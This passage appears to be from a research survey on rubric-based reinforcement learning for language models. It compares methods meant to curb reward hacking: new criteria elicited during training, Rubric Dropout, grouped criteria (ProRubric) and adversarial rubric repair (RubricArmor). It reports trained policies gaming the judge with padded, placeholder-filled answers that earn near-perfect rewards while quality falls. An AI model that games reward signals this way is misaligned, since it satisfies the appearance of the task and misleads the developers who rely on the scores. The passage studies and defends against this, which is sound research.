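Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, have a language model look for new criteria throughout training. At each step, the method works as follows for every prompt in the batch:

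1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a comparison model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, looking for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and for signs of gaming.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria, and a second call merges duplicates, leaving about eight.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

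A new criterion can affect the same update in which a trick first appears. The choice of comparison model may matter for tricks that spread slowly. The policy from the previous step would probably use such a trick almost as often as the current policy, so comparing the current policy with the starting model should reveal the trick more easily.

The researchers motivate the method with a bound on the error in the training update. Let $g_U$ be the update direction under a complete set of criteria, $g_R$ the direction under the current rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

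$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1.$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the second is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound, but only if it belongs in the complete set.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer also claims that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues describe that claim as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on the claim would reward a false statement.

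They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on human-written rubrics, with and without additions. One addition was the fixed requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues put in every checklist. The GPQA column below comes from separate runs on expert science and math prompts.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
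| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With fixed requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With new criteria, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With new criteria, compared with previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

New criteria drawn from pairs of responses beat the fixed requirements in every column of the results table. Their lead of about 10 points on AlpacaEval shrinks to between 0.1 and 1.2 points after the correction for length, so much of the lead probably came from longer answers. The researchers didn't track whether a stronger judge's scores eventually fell, so the results show that training improved but don't directly show that hacking decreased.

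Most of the common themes among the new criteria were additional merits, such as practicality and clear organization. Only about 8 percent of the changes fell under holistic evaluation and preventing gaming. The method also gives every new criterion a positive weight, which could worsen the imbalance toward presence criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Changing the rubric takes considerable compute. Three passes over the 1,500 general prompts require about 36,000 comparisons by o3-mini, plus the calls to merge criteria and the extra judging.

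### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the written criteria but leaves some of them out of the reward at each training step. The researchers proposed this after finding that, on prompts from outside the training collection, a stronger judge's scores rose and then fell while the training judge's kept rising. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. Rewards on the training prompts at that stage still averaged 98 percent in medicine and 95 percent in science.

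Dropout randomly removes a fraction $f$ of the criteria at each step but always keeps at least three. The reward is still the share of the weight that an answer earns, but only the remaining criteria count. All answers to a prompt share the same subset, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores based on different criteria.

Suppose $f$ is one half, and two answers each lead their group's average by 4 weighted points, before GRPO rescales the rewards. The first answer owes its whole lead to one criterion, while the second gains 1 point on each of four. If dropout treats each criterion independently, both leads average 2 points. But the first varies with a standard deviation of 2, because it is either 4 or 0, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1. In general, the variance is

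$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on that criterion minus the group's average. An advantage that depends on one heavily weighted criterion therefore becomes a noisier training signal than a broad advantage of the same size.

Dropout leaves the average incentive unchanged, so it should slow the learning of a narrow trick but not remove the reward for it. The researchers consider this an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

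The table shows the stronger judge's scores on the outside prompts, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size (parameters) | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

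Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In the largest science runs, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50 percent dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the no-dropout run at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. But finding that peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, while dropout needs no extra judge calls.

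The medical gains are uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The one setting they ran twice, 50 percent dropout with the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The largest science gains are more convincing because they are well above the difference between those two runs.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes all three only about one time in eight, so the policy usually still earns credit for that requirement. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. In the main comparison, it raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the later of two pairs of medical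 runs, and in the earlier pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

The researchers also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts differ most within a group. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. They suggest that reweighting may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Too much dropout also lowered the average, to 27.7 at 60 percent, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

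### Criteria that count only together

Dropout leaves the weighted sum in place, so easy criteria can still make up for a missed critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by grouping criteria. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for recommending fluids. An answer that misses the urgent-care advice but meets the other two criteria earns 0.5 under a weighted sum. If the three criteria are grouped so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any credit, it earns 0.

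The researchers call their method ProRubric. Before training, a language model divides each rubric of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go next. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j W_j \prod_{k \in G_j} g_k}{\sum_j W_j},$$

where $G_j$ is a group of criteria and $W_j$ is their combined weight. Each $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the answer meets every requirement in the group.

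Grouping changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose the policy advises on urgent care in 20 percent of answers, asks the baby's age in 60 percent and recommends fluids in 90 percent, independently. Under the sum, recommending fluids 10 percentage points more often raises the average reward by 0.02. With the group, it raises the average reward by only $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.012$, because most answers don't meet both of the other requirements. Advising on urgent care 10 percentage points more often raises the average reward by 0.05 under the sum and 0.054 with the group.

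The disadvantage is a sparser reward. At these rates, only 10.8 percent of answers meet all three requirements, and about 40 percent of eight-answer groups contain no answer that does. Those groups give GRPO no training signal, whereas a weighted sum would usually still give their answers different rewards. ProRubric's rubric groups follow the stages of the task, but they also let an answer that fails one group earn part of the reward. An all-or-nothing gate like Meta's does not allow this.

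The generator also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Failure clauses can thus add missing criteria as well as change the aggregation.

Both changes affected the reward before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to add an unnecessary high-risk test, ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8 points, while the weighted sum had hardly changed. Merely naming a relevant item raised ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points, less than a third of the increase in the weighted sum.

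The following table compares 4-billion-parameter policies after medical training. The first score column uses physicians' criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, and the second uses HealthBench's detailed rubrics.

| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
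| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping accounts for most of the improvement in medicine. The failure clauses add about two points, which is within the variation between runs. With a single group for the whole rubric, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of GRPO's answer groups. This didn't lower the score on the physicians' criteria, but it may explain the lower score on the detailed rubrics, because identical rewards weaken the training signal.

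Strict yes-or-no verdicts don't seem essential, since partial credit did almost as well. Having the judge give one score for the whole original list also did about as well as ProRubric. None of these rewards adds up a separate verdict on every criterion. In science, though, changing only the aggregation had recovered little, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, about two-thirds of the loss.

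The medical policy trained with ProRubric still scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Because the reward adds up the groups' scores, adding material to an answer can still raise the reward. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 under the weighted sum. Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric policy in 80 percent of decided comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33 percent.

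He et al. tested the stricter all-or-nothing reward for instruction following, which gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's average benchmark score from 51.4 to 58.1, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it to 53.6. The benchmark is also scored all-or-nothing, which favors the all-or-nothing reward, but the fractional reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4 versus 56.4). The starting model already met every criterion on about half the benchmark prompts, so sparse rewards were probably less of a problem than they would be with long medical rubrics.

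They also tried an equal mixture of the two rewards and report an average score of 55.7. The three category scores they list for the mixture average 52.8, so it's unclear whether it did better than the fractional reward.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for faults in a rubric before any policy trains on it. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

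1. An attacker model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
2. The judge scores the answer. If it doesn't earn full marks, the attack fails.
3. A separate quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision replaces the old rubric only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

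The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one of their examples, a rubric about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the continent. A false claim about the city's population could still pass.

Yang and colleagues first tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine sets of comparisons, average accuracy was 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 77.1 percent after RubricArmor repaired them. Zhang and colleagues' method, which refines rubrics by comparing excellent answers, reached 74.0 percent. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers, and to 72.8 percent when it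 wrote answers without deliberate defects. The repaired rubrics had almost the same number of criteria as the originals, so the gain did not come from longer rubrics.

They then trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Refined on excellent answers | RubricArmor |
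|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

The lead over refinement on excellent answers was 0.5 to 1.7 points. GPT-4.1 judged these results and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training rewards, so the two models may share some errors. The researchers present the length-corrected gains as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They compare only finished policies, so the results don't show whether quality peaked and then fell during training.

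An attacker may also find different faults from those a policy would exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggests that a flaw matters most if the policy already produces answers that trigger it, but RubricArmor's attacker doesn't use the policy's answers. The same language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a kind of defect it doesn't recognize could remain after every round.

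Each round can take several model calls per prompt, but the rounds stop early for more than half of the prompts. The developer only has to do this once, because the finished rubrics need no further changes during training.

### Which repairs researchers have compared

These methods address different faults, and some address more than one. The table lists the main fault and the closest comparison with another repair.

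| Repair | Main fault addressed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Self-praise that causes judge errors; missing criteria | New criteria during training; grouping |
| New criteria during training | Missing criteria | Fixed criteria |
| Rubric Dropout | Repeated exploitation of judge errors | Reweighting |
| Grouping | Aggregation; missing criteria, through failure clauses | A fixed criterion; reweighting; one overall score |
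| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Refinement on excellent answers |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most informative comparison, testing a fixed criterion with and without changes to aggregation. The criterion requires an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows scores on the physicians' criteria.

| Aggregation | Without the fixed criterion | With the fixed criterion |
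|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the fixed criterion raised the score by 8.2 points under the weighted sum and by 6.3 with ProRubric. Since each repair helped even with the other in place, missing criteria and aggregation seem to be partly separate problems. However, the fixed criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so its gain might be smaller on another test. The judge also applied it unreliably. In a sample of verdicts that the untrained model's answers failed the criterion, a stronger judge found 52 percent unwarranted. Even the best combination scored 10 points below the untrained model.

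No published study compares dropout, adding criteria during training, and RubricArmor. Yang and colleagues say their method complements the other two but don't test the combination.

Some of these methods could also interfere with each other. Grouping is meant to keep an answer that fails the most important criterion from earning full marks. But 50 percent dropout removes that criterion on about half of the steps, and such an answer can then still earn full marks. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting essential criteria from dropout but doesn't test this.
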